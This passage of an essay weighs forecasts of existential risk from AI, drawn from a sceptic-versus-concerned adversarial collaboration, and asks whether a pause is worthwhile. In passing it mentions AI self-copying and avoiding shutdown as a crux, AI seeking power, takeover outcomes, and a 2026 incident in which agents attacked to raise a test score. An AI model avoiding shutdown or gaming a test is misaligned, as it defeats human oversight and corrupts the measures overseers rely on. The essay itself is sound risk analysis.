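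The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so their disagreement is less likely to be due to misunderstanding.

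They forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count, so these figures leave out some bad outcomes.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
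| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small shift among the concerned participants wasn't mainly due to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in capability research now looked more likely, so that person may not have become more hopeful about muddling through.

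The experiment also didn't test the claim of near-certain failure, because no participant believed it. The highest forecast at the start was 65%. The participants would mostly fit the middle or optimistic views above, and eight weeks still hardly narrowed their disagreement.

This is not unusual for adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

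### Why near-term evidence explained so little

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers might change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

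The average covers both possible answers, so one of them could still change someone's forecast a lot. In an example from the study, a sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the forecast to 3.37%, while a reassuring one would lower it to 0.41%. The researchers consider a question like this fairly informative, yet even the worrying answer would leave the sceptic far below the concerned group.

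The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would change their minds if AI systems displayed the dangers in practice. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 comes closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though the agents were trying to raise a test score rather than gain lasting power. Nobody seems to have asked the same people what they think now.

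It makes sense to wait for demonstrations before giving most forecasts much weight. But if MIRI is right about the critical try, the most convincing demonstration would come too late to act on.

The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Someone who thinks that change is four centuries away will see little gain in a pause this decade, however seriously they take the danger.

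One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is reasonable for precautions that can hardly do harm, such as better security, but wrong for a pause that might backfire. If the risk of missing a good outcome is 1%, a pause can improve the odds by at most one percentage point. If a failed pause would lower them by even one point, the pause needs at least a 50% chance of holding to break even.

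### What each camp got wrong before

Since discussion settles so little, one might give more credence to whichever side has predicted better. The first results from the 2022 tournament favour the more worried side on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. On the four about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

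Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI should have moved to about 79% trust in the experts and 21% in the superforecasters after that one result. But both groups had considered the result unlikely, and how fast AI advances is a different question from how dangerous it is.

On the other questions, the superforecasters' tendency to predict slow change served them better. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also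 found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

Among the pessimists, Yudkowsky has the most closely examined record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, written after Yudkowsky began to say publicly that doom was virtually certain, Ben Garfinkel argues that readers shouldn't defer to him more than to other clever people who have long studied the subject. Besides the failed forecast about nanotechnology, Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers having a crucial insight and building, with little computing power, an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least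 plausible that economic output would then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. He also took the dangers of superintelligence seriously long before most AI researchers did, and he won his bet with Paul Christiano about AI's progress in mathematics. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is best read as a warning about Yudkowsky's confidence, because Garfinkel says he mostly doesn't engage with the arguments.

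The 2008 prediction is more relevant than the others because it concerns how AI would develop. Progress has so far depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which makes it more visible and gives governments something to control. AI has developed less suddenly than Yudkowsky expected but faster than the sceptical superforecasters expected, which seems to favour views between the two.

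### Who has reasons to believe what

Few people who think building AI will probably kill everyone take jobs building it, just as few who think AI is harmless work in AI safety. So the employees who know most about unreleased systems are probably more optimistic than outsiders with the same knowledge would be. Many also own shares that a pause could make less valuable.

The pessimists' interests are less financial. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that if people in AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, and compared the sense of purpose this gives them to religious stories of salvation and damnation. Superforecasters, by contrast, would lose very little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3% instead of 0.1%.

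Opinions within each camp also depend on one another. One of the most informative questions for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because trusted people changing their minds would signal new evidence, though deference could also explain it. Either way, a hundred people who trust the same few thinkers provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached their conclusions separately.

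Vested interests and selection effects are reasons to give less weight to what people say they believe, but not to an argument that anyone can check.

Muddling through also tends to leave the decision to people who are more optimistic about AI than average, even if the average opinion is correct. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines situations in which any one of several parties can act on behalf of everyone. Even if they all mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. Under muddling through, a developer who puts *m* at 95% can go ahead although most others put it at 60%, while a developer who puts it at 5% can stop only its own work.

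### Better arguments and average opinions

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts that this applies to real disagreements, mainly because people start from different beliefs. The participants in the collaboration clearly did. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction.

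MIRI's best defence is that none of this refutes its argument. If one side has reasoned correctly and the other hasn't, averaging their views just adds error. The Olympiad forecasts are a small example. Averaging the two groups' figures would have put the chance of a gold medal at about 5%, a worse forecast than the experts' own. A reader who has studied MIRI's argument and found no mistake can reasonably give it more credence than its share of supporters would suggest. If that reader starts at 20% and thinks a correct argument would be four times as likely as a flawed one to survive such scrutiny, their credence rises to 50%. In the mixture above, the break-even chance then falls from 32% to 22%.

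The sceptics' best answer is that people are bad at recognising when they are in that position. The commenter on the collaboration wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they look good. Academic philosophy is full of arguments with plausible premises that completely convince their supporters and hardly anyone else. An argument that fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The commenter would have felt differently if the superforecasters' estimates had risen even to 1% or 2%. The tournament supports this caution, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

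Another commenter replied that the concerned side has to use long arguments. Nobody has ever built superintelligence, so a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would come about. This explains why the arguments are long, but, as the first commenter answered, it doesn't make them more reliable. A better reply is that the historical record is weak evidence here. Humanity's record of survival would be unbroken until it went extinct, and humanity has never faced a more intelligent species.

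MIRI's argument has survived much criticism, and some of its weaker predictions look better after 2026. But most of its informed critics, including many who are very worried about AI, accept a double-digit risk and reject near-certainty. Even a careful argument on this subject also has a substantial chance of being flawed. A credence of 10–20% in the pessimist's row of the first table seems reasonable, though no calculation can establish it. It would put the break-even chance between 32% and 36%, given the invented numbers for the other two views.

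A single figure may also be more precise than the evidence allows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probabilities aren't always the best tool. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and picking a number in between hides the fact that nobody has looked at those three sides.

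The same approach works for the claim of near-certain failure. If someone can only place their credence in the pessimist between 5% and 50%, the pause's break-even chance of holding is between 39% (at 5% credence) and 22% (at 50%). The proposed pause is worth attempting at any credence in that range if its chance of holding is above 39%, and at none of them if its chance is below 22%. The person needs a more exact opinion about MIRI's argument only if the chance lies between those two figures.
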